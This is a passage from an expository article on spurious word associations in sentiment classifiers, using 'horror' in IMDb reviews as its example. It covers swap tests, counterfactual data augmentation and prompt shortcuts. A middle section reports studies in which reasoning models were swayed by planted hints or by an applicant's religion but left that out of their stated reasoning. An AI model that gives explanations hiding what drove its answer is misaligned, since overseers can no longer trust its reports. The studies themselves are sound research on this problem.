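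The result also seems strange, since a classifier that gets 92% of reviews right must be using opinions somehow. Ravuru and Srivastava say they expected it, because the task measures sentiment words. They conclude that BERT has learned to ignore these word patterns as surface clues and uses signals that belong to the task. The test can't support that conclusion, because every edit has to preserve the sentiment.

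The linear classifier from the saliency example gives "dull" a weight of −1.9 in the review "A horror film with excellent acting and a dull ending". Deleting the word lowers the probability of a negative verdict by 43 points. Replacing "a dull ending" with "an ending that dragged" keeps the complaint. If "dragged" has a weight of −1.8, the probability falls by only about 2 points, from 65% to 62% (both rounded). By the three-point rule, this classifier doesn't rely on "dull", although the word has the largest weight in the review.

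The small changes on IMDb show that BERT doesn't need these particular words when something else in the review expresses the same opinion, not that it ignores opinion words. Ravuru and Srivastava also erased features from BERT's internal representation of each review, and accuracy on IMDb fell from 92% to 72%. Their method may have erased other signs of opinion as well, but accuracy probably wouldn't have fallen so far if BERT had been ignoring what was erased.

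The paper's results on toxic comments also count against its explanation. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" are as central to toxicity as "terrible" is to a bad review, yet removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Length may explain the difference, because a short comment may contain little besides one insult, while a long film review usually repeats its verdict in several ways.

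The IMDb test is weak for other reasons too. It used a single training run of one model, whereas the inference results come from three runs of each of two models. It also measured changes in probability, which are tiny when a classifier is confident. If "horror" has a weight of −0.5, removing it moves an evenly balanced review by 12 percentage points, but it moves a strongly positive review with a sum of 5 by only a quarter of a point. An average over mostly confident predictions could easily stay below three points even if the classifier uses the word every time.

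The test requires an edit that leaves the review's verdict unchanged. Edits to opinion words fail this requirement, but an edit to "horror" can meet it by changing only the film's genre. Any change in the model's output is then a response to genre. In the linear example, replacing "horror" with a word of weight zero lowers the probability of a negative verdict by about 12 points, which the three-point rule would detect.

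### A protocol for "horror"

The 25,000 test reviews are the natural place to start, since a classifier may have memorized some of its training reviews. Someone then has to read the test reviews that contain "horror" and set aside the ones that don't use the word to name a genre.

In the remaining reviews, a short program replaces "horror" with another genre word that fits before "film", such as "western", "crime" or "war", and leaves every other word unchanged, including the opinion words. Using several replacements and reporting each result is better, because the classifier may have learned an association with "western" too. Replacing "film" with "picture" in the same reviews shows roughly how much the output changes after a harmless edit.

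A few people should then label a sample of the edited reviews without seeing the originals. If their labels match the original ones, the swap hasn't changed the correct label. Some reviews will be exceptions and belong in a separate group. For example, replacing "horror film" with "western" in "scary for a horror film" turns praise into an odd remark.

One should record the change in the classifier's log odds, the sum $z$ before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability, because the probability of a confident prediction can barely change even when the log odds change a lot. One should also record the number of changed labels, which shows how often the word makes a practical difference. The test needs several training runs because the model from one run may have learned a quirk that the others didn't.

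Replacing the word "horror" leaves other clues in the review, such as vampires, from which a classifier can still recognize a horror film. To test its reliance on genre as a whole, one can use a language model to rewrite the plot details too. But language models also make corrections they weren't asked to make. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typing errors to IMDb reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether the review began with one. GPT-4o corrected the typing errors as well. They scored the texts with a reward model, a program that rates the quality of writing, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A naive comparison would have attributed this increase to the change in the opening letter.

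Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting each text twice. The second rewrite restores the original property, and they compare the two rewritten texts, both of which have been tidied. In the example, both scored −5.6, so the measured effect was zero, as it should be. For genre, one would turn a horror review into a review of a western, turn that back into a horror review, and compare the classifier's outputs for the two rewrites. This works if the language model makes the same sort of unwanted changes in both directions and if those changes add the same amount to the output whatever the genre. Reber and colleagues also used the method to measure how a review's length affects a sentiment classifier's output. The estimate stayed near zero even when they picked the reviews so that long ones were mostly positive.

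The labels need a comparison within genres, which one can look up on IMDb, as Nyberg did. Within each genre $g$, one compares the share of negative reviews with and without the word, then averages the differences according to how many of the reviews with "horror" belong to each genre:

$$\sum_g P(g\mid\text{horror})\,\big[P(\text{neg}\mid\text{horror},g)-P(\text{neg}\mid\text{no horror},g)\big]$$

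Comparing reviews within each genre is also matching, but on genre instead of wording. Overlap is no longer a problem as long as plenty of reviews in each genre lack the word. In the original worked example, the gap within genres is zero. In the version where 60 more reviewers use "horror" to condemn a film, the raw gap between reviews with and without the word is 15 points, and the gap within genres is 4. Those 4 points come from reviewers using "horror" as a verdict, so a classifier has good reason to use them.

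A neural classifier may also have learned a negative association with the word during its earlier training on other text. *Gender Bias in BERT* (2023) addresses the same problem for gender words by removing them from the IMDb reviews used to train the classifier, so any bias the classifier shows toward them must come from BERT's earlier training. For "horror", one would train a second classifier on reviews with genre words removed and repeat the swap. If "horror" still lowers the output, at least part of the effect didn't come from IMDb ratings.

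Finally, one can compare the classifier's scores for unedited reviews with the same number of stars. If the classifier scores eight-star reviews of horror films lower than eight-star reviews of other films, but swapping the word "horror" doesn't change the scores, it may be detecting the genre from words such as "gore" and "slasher". People who love horror films may also praise them in grimmer language. The double rewrite can help distinguish these explanations if it changes the plot details and leaves the praise unchanged.

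## Do current language models still use such words?

Current language models probably still use such words, though the evidence is indirect. Researchers have tested recent models on restaurant reviews, loan applications and hospital records, and on film reviews that mention comedy or music. None of these studies swapped a genre word such as "horror" in a review and measured how a current model's verdict changed.

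A large language model first learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. In that collection, "horror" appears in war memoirs and news reports as well as in film reviews. The model also learns how people use opinion words, so it should misclassify "not good" or a sarcastic "masterpiece" less often than a bag-of-words classifier does. Even BERT, an early and small example, is much more accurate than a bag-of-words classifier on reviews that editors have revised to reverse the verdict.

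A model that interprets opinion words more accurately should rely less on genre, but it will still use genre to some extent as long as reviews leave some doubt about the star rating. Pretraining may also teach the model to associate "horror" with negative reviews, since web text includes many complaints about bad horror films.

### Fine-tuning on reviews

Fine-tuning, which is further training on labeled examples of one task, can bring back a dataset's associations. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) found that fine-tuning on data with such associations distorts how a model represents irrelevant words relative to genuine opinion words. Its human annotators confirmed spurious words such as "sleeps" and "bottom" in film reviews and "flashy" in Amazon reviews, but no film genres.

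A language model can also learn to associate a label with a whole concept, and then apply that association to words that never appeared in the labeled data. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which most training reviews that mention food are positive. The model then labels a complaint about an "overdressed and underwhelming" Thai steak positive, even though no training review mentioned Thai steak.

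To measure this on IMDb reviews, they had ChatGPT mark which ones mentioned acting, comedy or music. They then compared a classifier's accuracy $A$ on reviews with and without a concept $c$, separately for positive and negative reviews:

$$\text{bias}=\big[A_{+}(c)-A_{+}(\text{no }c)\big]-\big[A_{-}(c)-A_{-}(\text{no }c)\big]$$

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of positive reviews, whether or not they mention comedy. It correctly labels 94% of negative reviews that don't mention comedy, but only 90% of those that do. The bias is then 4 points, so the classifier leans towards "positive" when a review mentions comedy.

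Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and Llama 2 7B, and gave GPT-3.5 eight labeled examples in a prompt. They also made one-sided versions of the training data and prompts, in which every review that mentioned the concept was positive.

| Model | Training data or examples | Acting | Comedy | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Original | 3.7 | 2.5 | 12.1 |
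| DistilBERT | One-sided | 8.7 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 3.5 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | One-sided | 4.6 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Balanced | 3.6 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | One-sided | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

Of the concepts tested, comedy comes closest to a test of genre words. Its bias is small in DistilBERT and smaller in Llama 2, where one-sided training didn't increase it. This is mildly encouraging about "horror", but the measure compares different reviews rather than two versions of the same review. Negative reviews that mention music may often praise it before condemning the film, which would make them harder to classify even for a model that had learned no link between music and sentiment. With balanced examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 shows a bias of 6.4 for music. Zhou and colleagues attribute the bias that remains to associations already in the model, but harder reviews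 could explain it equally well. The increases in DistilBERT for acting and comedy are better evidence of learned associations, because only the training data changed.

Hiding the ten words most closely tied to each concept lowered DistilBERT's bias for comedy from 2.5 to 1.1 and for music from 12.1 to 8.3, but raised it for acting from 3.7 to 4.8. Zhou and colleagues think associations spread between words because the model represents related words in similar ways. In shoe reviews, for example, "small" and "sizing" fell into the same cluster. If this explanation is right, a model could still learn the same association from "gore" and "slasher" even if "horror" were deleted from the training reviews.

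Stronger associations have clearer effects. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on restaurant reviews with scores from 0 to 4. They kept only reviews that mentioned ambiance and scored 3 or 4, or that didn't mention it and scored lower. The model was then less accurate on test reviews where this link was reversed. Training it with an instruction to rate reviews that mentioned ambiance higher, then testing it without the instruction, restored most of the lost accuracy. Instructions about food or shoe size worked much less well, so the model had evidently learned something specific to ambiance. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes the same kind of learning from similarly filtered reviews.

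Both filters removed every counterexample, whereas 39% of the reviews with "horror" in the worked example are positive, so a model that guessed from that word alone would often be wrong during training. The restaurant experiments therefore show that a model of this size can learn a shortcut with no counterexamples, but not how much it would rely on a weaker one. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT on unfiltered IMDb reviews, but only for opinion words.

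### Examples in a prompt

Many people now classify reviews without training a classifier. They give a language model an instruction and a few labeled examples, then ask it to label the next review. Researchers call this in-context learning. A small set of examples can also contain accidental patterns.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted such patterns in prompts for the older GPT-2 and OPT models. They added a neutral word or sentence to the end of every example with one label, then to the end of test sentences with the other label. With ordinary examples, the largest model, OPT-13B, got 96% of a set of film-review sentences right. The planted word lowered that by 21 points, and the sentence "This is a shortcut." lowered it by 34. (The paper gives the word as "water" in one place and "movie" in another.)

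Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely on shortcuts more. On the film sentences, the planted word lowered OPT-2.7B's score by less than one point, which fits that conclusion. But on the task of finding a director's name in a sentence, a planted word lowered OPT-1.3B's score by 16 points and OPT-13B's by only 7, so the trend doesn't hold on every task.

One planted sentence among eight examples did more damage than four did. This matters for "horror" because, if the word occurs in 7.8% of reviews as in the worked example, about 48% of prompts with eight randomly chosen reviews would contain it at least once. When only one of the eight contains it, that review is positive 39% of the time. A prompt could therefore link "horror" to either label by accident, whatever the word's association in the full dataset. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment, since Tang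 and colleagues found smaller effects when the planted text appeared at random positions, and a genre word can appear anywhere in a long review. Zhou and colleagues' one-sided prompts raised GPT-3.5's bias for comedy by only about two points, and its accuracy stayed near 95%.

More recent tests have looked at the labels in a prompt rather than the words. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight examples that all had the same label, then tested them on texts that needed the opposite one. On sentiment, three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were 84 to 100 percentage points less accurate than with balanced labels. These were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models made the same mistake when given the raw prompt, and the usual chat format reduced the problem in at least one of them.

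Liu also looked inside a small Llama model as it sorted descriptions of cats and dogs. Midway through the network, the right answer was ahead almost every time, but the later layers replaced it with the label from the examples. So a model can process a text correctly and still give an answer that doesn't follow from it.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) swapped the labels on the examples, so that praise counted as negative, and concluded in its subtitle that small language models "cannot flip their labels". If that holds generally, a few odd examples won't make a model treat "excellent" as negative. Its reading of "horror" may be easier to change, because pretraining links that word less firmly to a verdict on a film.

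### Labels without human supervision

Unsupervised elicitation tries to get labels from a language model without using any labeled reviews. One such method makes two versions of each statement, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No", and trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to give the two versions confident, opposite scores. This training goal doesn't specify which property of the text the scores should track.

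Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods with Llama 3.1 8B on texts that had more than one obvious property. When prompted to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. When prompted to judge whether comments were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. In math problems, adding a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points, while changing the grammatical tense usually lowered it by less than two.

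This failure can occur without a confounder. In the political statements, leaning and accuracy were uncorrelated, and the methods sorted the statements by the more prominent property. Such a method could sort reviews of horror films and romantic comedies by genre even if audiences liked both equally. That is less likely with ordinary film reviews, where the verdict is usually prominent. Canavan and colleagues list sentiment among the properties that these methods may detect instead of truth.

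### A gender word in hospital records

The experiment most like the proposed swap of "horror" for "western" comes from medicine. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether patients had each of 16 diseases, based on their hospital discharge summaries. They asked each question twice, changing only the patient's gender in the prompt. The answer changed for 9.7% of summaries when the question was about gout, 53.5% when it was about hypertension, and about a quarter overall.

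Some diseases are more common in one sex, but these summaries already describe the patient's diagnoses and medication, so the base rate adds little, just as genre adds little to a clearly worded review. Some of the answers might also have changed after a harmless edit, because a small model that gives two answers nearly equal probability can easily switch between them, but 53.5% is still a large share.

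Telling the model to rely only on clinical findings increased its total number of errors. The instruction corrected 12.9% of the wrong answers but made 2.8% of the right ones wrong, and right answers were far more common. An instruction to ignore a film's genre might fail in the same way. Sakib and colleagues' own method, which adjusts an answer according to how the model's preference changes from layer to layer, reduced the share of answers that changed with gender from 25.1% to 21.5%.

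### Reasons given in words

Unlike a bag-of-words classifier, a language model can explain its label in sentences. Suppose that a language model weighs the words in the review "A horror film with excellent acting and a dull ending" as the linear classifier did. The sum is −0.6, so the label is negative. Replacing "horror" with "western", which had a weight of 0.2, raises the sum to 0.1 and makes the label positive. If prompted for an explanation, the model could cite the dull ending in the first case and the excellent acting in the second. Both are genuine evidence, but neither explanation would mention the word that decided the label.

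Researchers study such omissions by planting a cue and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that suggesting an answer in the prompt could sway models even when their reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. In 2025, Chen and colleagues (not the team that compared SHAP methods) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

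Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted it as influential if the model switched to that answer. Of 10,276 such cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7%, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. The kind of hint mattered as well:

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
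|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The overall rate depends on how the reasoning is judged. It was 82.6% with another automatic method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure, and Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints. I therefore trust the differences between hints more than any single percentage.

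Many users see only the final answer and a short justification, not the full reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. In 55.4% of them the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't, and in another 11.8% neither did. Someone who read only the final answer would have seen no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases.

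A planted hint is much more conspicuous than a genre word. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler cues in seven models' hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They used a language model to propose details that might sway a decision and to write versions of each application with and without them. They reported a detail if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

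One of their examples closely resembles the imagined film review. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application, then approved it after the researchers changed one sentence about the applicant's religion. In its first explanation, the model treated the applicant's debts as too large for the income. In the second, it treated the same figures as acceptable given the good credit record. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasoning for 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. Most of the other effects were between two and six points, and they included a preference for formal writing in two of the models.

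Arcuschin and colleagues didn't count a detail as cited if the reasoning merely repeated it. A test of "horror" would need the same rule, because almost any explanation of a verdict on a horror film will mention the genre in passing. Searching for the word therefore wouldn't show whether the model gave it as a reason.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, because the hint may work by changing the reasoning itself. In one of its examples, a model that had seen a hint began to interpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. The steps it wrote may still be the ones that led to its answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may instead act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences without being mentioned. In a film review, "horror" might lead a model to read "I couldn't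 sleep for a week" as praise, which would be a sensible use of genre. It might also make the model dwell on the dull ending and pass over the acting. An explanation that cites the ending would then describe a real step in the reasoning, but a developer looking for confounded words would learn nothing from it about "horror".

A faithful saliency map shows that "horror" had some influence on the label, but a viewer may mistake the word for a complaint. The explanation in words instead gives the viewer a good reason for the label and hides the influence of the genre. Misreading the map is easier to correct, because the viewer can at least test the highlighted word. Maps can also work for prompted models. When Tang and colleagues used LIME on their prompts, the planted words got high scores.

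When a model explains its verdicts in words, a developer needs another source for suspicions about what influences them. Arcuschin and colleagues got theirs from a language model that was given only 30 of the applications for each task. A language model given 30 film reviews would very likely suggest that genre might sway a verdict, and a developer could then test this by swapping "horror" for "western".

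## Can a classifier be trained to rely on evidence?

To some extent, a classifier can be trained to rely on evidence. Kaushik and colleagues expanded the training data with rewritten reviews that kept the same film but changed the verdict. Deleting "horror" from the training reviews instead would leave other signs of the genre in place, and a developer can delete only the words that somebody already suspects.

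### Rewriting reviews to reverse the verdict

The researchers hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write counterfactual revisions of film reviews. Each worker had to rewrite a review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Two people revised each of 2,500 reviews, and each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65. The researchers read the revisions and rejected about 2% of them. They then kept one accepted revision of each review, chosen at random, except for 60 reviews where they had rejected both.

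Many edits replaced one adjective with another, but some were subtler. One editor turned a world that "is fantastic" into one that "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to make the praise sarcastic, and a third changed a written score from 3 stars to 8. Two editors working on the same review seldom changed the same places. The overlap averaged 25.5% (100% would mean identical positions) and fell to 16.2% for the longest reviews.

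The researchers then trained classifiers on originals, revisions or both, and tested them on new reviews of each kind. These are the accuracies, in percent, for a support vector machine (SVM) and for BERT:

| Training reviews | SVM: originals | SVM: revisions | BERT: originals | BERT: revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
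| Both | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 revisions | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

After training on a small sample of original reviews alone, the SVM did no better than guessing on revised reviews. Training on 19,000 originals raised its accuracy on revisions to only 60.9%, whereas adding 1,707 revisions to the small sample raised it to 87.3%. BERT had less room to improve because it already classified most revisions correctly.

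Training on the mixture of original and revised reviews made both classifiers slightly less accurate on original reviews. Compared with training on the same number of originals, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points for the SVM and 1.7 for BERT. Neither classifier lost accuracy when the researchers added the revisions to all 19,000 originals.

High accuracy on revisions could partly reflect the editors' habits, since the same group of workers wrote the training and test revisions. Reviews and posts from other sources are a better test. Each classifier here had 3,400 training reviews, either all originals or half originals and half revisions:

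| Test data | SVM: originals only | SVM: with revisions | BERT: originals only | BERT: with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

Kaushik and colleagues made this comparison for five kinds of classifier and three sources. Revisions helped in 14 of the 15 cases.

### What happens to the weight of "horror"

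If the proportions of the worked example hold, 133 of the 1,707 training reviews contain "horror", and 81 of those are negative. The editors reverse every verdict but keep the word, so the counts for the revisions are the mirror image:

| Reviews with "horror" | Negative | Positive | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 81 | 52 | 0.44 |
| Revisions | 52 | 81 | −0.44 |
| Both | 133 | 133 | 0 |

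In the combined data, "horror" by itself does not predict the verdict, so a classifier trained on that data should give it little weight. In the revisions alone, the word is more common in positive reviews, which helps to explain why a classifier trained only on revisions does badly on originals. In Kaushik and colleagues' linear models, "horror", "romantic" and the other seemingly irrelevant words had large weights after training on originals or revisions alone, but not after training on both.

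The balancing also works for "gore", "slasher", the director's name and anything else the editors leave unchanged. Its main advantage over deleting suspicious words is that nobody has to list them in advance.

The weight on "horror" may not fall exactly to zero, because a word with balanced counts can still get weight as a suppressor, by correcting for another feature. A flexible classifier could also learn to recognize revisions and treat "horror" as negative in originals and positive in revisions. Kaushik and colleagues considered this risk and trained classifiers to tell originals from revisions. BERT was right 77.3% of the time and the SVM 67.4%, compared with 50% by chance. BERT's gains on Yelp and Amazon suggest that it learned more than how to recognize revisions, but they don't rule out that it treats genre words differently in originals and revisions.

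If the method works, accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews should fall slightly, because genre carries some information about the star rating.

### Genre explains only part of the drop

The SVM's fall from 80.0% to 51.0% reflects more than its reliance on genre. In the worked example, "horror" appears in fewer than 8% of reviews, so a classifier that got every one of them wrong would lose less than 8 points. Other genre words contribute to the fall, but so do names, plot details and every other clue in the text that the editors left unchanged.

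A bag-of-words classifier also misclassifies some revised reviews because it handles sarcasm and phrases such as "supposed to be fantastic" badly, a problem unrelated to confounding. An editor may also reverse a long review by changing its main judgments but leaving a few minor compliments or complaints, which can then outweigh the changes in the classifier's score.

Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the training reviews and tested on complete originals to find out how much the unchanged text reveals. The SVM got 57.8% right and BERT 49.2%, so the SVM learned a little from the remaining text and BERT learned nothing useful. But when the group later replaced the edited words with random ones, an SVM got 76.7% right, so it is uncertain how strong the clues in the unchanged text are.

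### Revisions without human editors

Paying people to revise reviews is slow, and several groups have automated the work. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* replaces opinion words with antonyms from an online dictionary and reverses the label. The program finds the opinion words by taking each word with a large weight and looking for a nearly identical context with the opposite label, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". For film reviews it selected 32 words, and human annotators accepted 27 of them.

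The table shows the accuracy of logistic regression on IMDb reviews, in percent:

| Revisions added to the training data | Original reviews | Human revisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Antonyms for words that the program selected | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Antonyms for 282 words that people selected | 77.3 | 85.7 |
| Human revisions | 81.8 | 86.9 |

With a good word list, antonyms nearly match human revisions on the harder test, and about 100 words give most of the benefit. But antonyms lower the score on ordinary reviews by 4.3 points with the human list and 7.4 with the automatic one, much more than human revisions do.

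The weights moved in the right direction, with "movie" going from −0.236 to 0.028 and "good" from 0.231 to 0.714, so the classifier now labeled "Really good movie" positive. The weight of "free" in Kindle reviews shrank only from −1.41 to −0.92. The program can revise a text only if the text contains a word on the list. As a result, many complaints about free books never got a positive counterpart.

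Replacing words with their antonyms can also produce wrong labels. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a player who "unfortunately" had to rent a games console but couldn't wait to buy the game. Changing the word to "fortunately" leaves the review favorable, but the substitution method labels it negative.

In *Exploring the Efficacy of Automatically Generated Counterfactuals for Sentiment Analysis*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) had a language model propose the replacements and kept only revisions that stayed close to the original. Adding these revisions doubled the training data and raised BERT's accuracy on original reviews from 87.4% to 90.6%. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT had reached 90.2% with 3,400 ordinary reviews, so most of the gain on IMDb may have come from having more text.

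Their results for larger models suggest that current systems may need less of this training. Three large pretrained models already classified 93% to 94% of the human revisions correctly before seeing any revisions. Adding automatic revisions to the training data changed their accuracy on the original reviews by less than a percentage point, and one model got slightly worse.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the explanations changed. In a sentence that praised a director's "superb directing skills", BERT had given "film" a score of 0.446 and "superb" 0.213. After training with revisions, "film" scored 0.019 and "superb" 0.627. Yang and colleagues show this intended change for only two sentences. If it holds generally, a faithful saliency map will also look more plausible, because the classifier itself relies on the words a person would cite.

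Howard and colleagues allowed larger changes. They used versions of GPT-2 trained on only positive or only negative text, and required each new sentence to mention the same things as the original, such as "movie" and "plot devices". To separate the effect of revisions from that of extra data, they also compared training sets of equal size, each with 8,173 sentences. The classifier was RoBERTa:

| Source of the revisions | Original IMDb reviews | Human revisions | Amazon | Twitter |
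|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 77.9 |
| Antonyms | 92.7 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 77.6 |
| GPT-2 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 78.7 |
| People | 93.1 | 96.1 | 91.9 | 80.3 |

All three kinds of revision lowered scores on original reviews by at most half a point. They improved scores on human revisions but had only a modest effect on other sources. The researchers read 50 of the GPT-2 revisions and found that only about half reversed the sentiment, so some of the benefit may have come from more varied wording.

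Newer methods check the revisions more carefully. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) used GPT-5-mini to revise sentence pairs for the inference task, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the original data, "nobody is" in the second sentence always appeared with the label "contradiction". GPT-5-mini kept that sentence and rewrote the first so that a different label applied, and two language models then had to approve the result. In the revised pairs, "nobody is" appeared with "contradiction" only half the time.

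A small relative of BERT initially classified both members of a pair correctly 63.5% of the time. Further training on such pairs raised this to 81.0%, but accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. When Román Jaimes mixed in an equal number of ordinary examples, drawing new ones for each round of training, ordinary accuracy was 88.4% and the gain on pairs remained. Much of the drop in ordinary accuracy was therefore due to the training method. However, the test pairs were produced by the same process as the training pairs, so the gain may be smaller on revisions written by someone else.

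*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) also found that checking revisions helps. Its classifiers judge opinions about one aspect of a product or service at a time. Checked revisions raised accuracy on revised pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, while revisions from a prompt alone raised it to 68.7%. Ordinary accuracy rose from 87.2% to 88.4%. *SALAD* (2025) trains a classifier to keep each text apart from a reversed version written by a language model.

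### Would more ordinary data do as well?

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) raised this objection in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. Kaushik and colleagues had also collected revisions for the inference task, which gave them 8,300 examples, 1,700 of them originals. Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa separately on this set and on 8,300 ordinary examples, and found that the revisions gave no advantage when they tested both versions on sentences from other sources.

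RoBERTa did worse on one test after training with revisions than after training on the 1,700 originals alone. The test added the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence. This introduces a negation but doesn't change the answer.

Huang and colleagues suggest lack of variety as a likely reason. A revision repeats most of its original, so the set with revisions had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. If writing a new example takes about as long as revising an old one, they see no obvious reason to pay for revisions as training data.

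The objection is weaker for film reviews, where Kaushik and colleagues also compared equal amounts of data and found gains on other sources. But IMDb reviews come with star ratings, so new labeled examples take almost no work to collect. BERT got 93.2% of IMDb reviews right when trained on 19,000 originals and 88.5% when trained on the small mixture, so someone who only wants to predict IMDb ratings would do better to collect more reviews.

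### When editors leave evidence unchanged

Balancing the data stops "horror" from predicting the verdict, but it does the same to any genuine evidence the editors leave unchanged. Suppose "slow" appears as a complaint in 100 reviews, 61 of them negative. If the editors reverse each verdict by changing only other words, the original and edited reviews together will include 100 negative and 100 positive reviews with "slow", and the word will predict the verdict no better than "horror" does.

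*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) analyzes this with a linear Gaussian model in which the label influences the features. The features are two pieces of genuine evidence and one spurious feature, such as genre. Each feature averages $\mu$ in positive texts and $-\mu$ in negative ones, with variance 1 around that average. The values of $\mu^2$ for the two pieces of evidence add up to 1, and $\mu^2$ for the spurious feature is also 1. Editors reverse only the first piece of evidence, for which $\mu^2 = a$.

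If $a$ is 0.4, least squares gives these weights, as multiples of each feature's average:

| Feature | Ideal weight | Ordinary data | With incomplete revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that editors change | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Evidence that editors leave | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Genre | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The revisions remove genre, but they remove the second piece of evidence too. To measure the damage, Joshi and He compare each model's output with that of the ideal model on data where genre no longer goes with the label. The average squared difference is 1/6, or 0.167, for ordinary data. With incomplete revisions it is

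$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

which is 0.214 in this example. So the revisions have made the classifier worse. Joshi and He state that this happens whenever

$$a<\frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6}\approx 0.767$$

Solving the model as they describe it gives a lower threshold, 0.5, where the expression above equals 1/6. With either threshold, revisions help only if the editors change most of the evidence. If the editors change all of it, $a$ is 1 and the error is zero.

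Joshi and He found similar behavior in the inference data. They sorted the revisions by type of edit, such as inserting words or changing a negation, and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. The model trained on insertions classified 79.3% of new insertions correctly, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary data. On changes of negation, the model trained on insertions scored 55.0% and the one trained on ordinary data scored 69.3%. Training on more types of edit improved accuracy on other sources even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

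The editors also strengthened an old shortcut, since "no" and "not" went with "contradiction" even more often in the revised data than in the originals. This is probably because adding a negation is an easy way to create a contradiction. On examples where negation words mislead, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%. People editing film reviews could similarly create a new shortcut, for instance by often writing "supposed to be" to turn praise into criticism.

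It is unclear how much evidence the editors of the film reviews left unchanged. Two editors rarely changed the same passages, which suggests that each missed some evidence. But BERT learned nothing useful from reviews with the edited passages removed, and it should have learned something if plenty of clear opinion remained.

### Classifiers that select a rationale first

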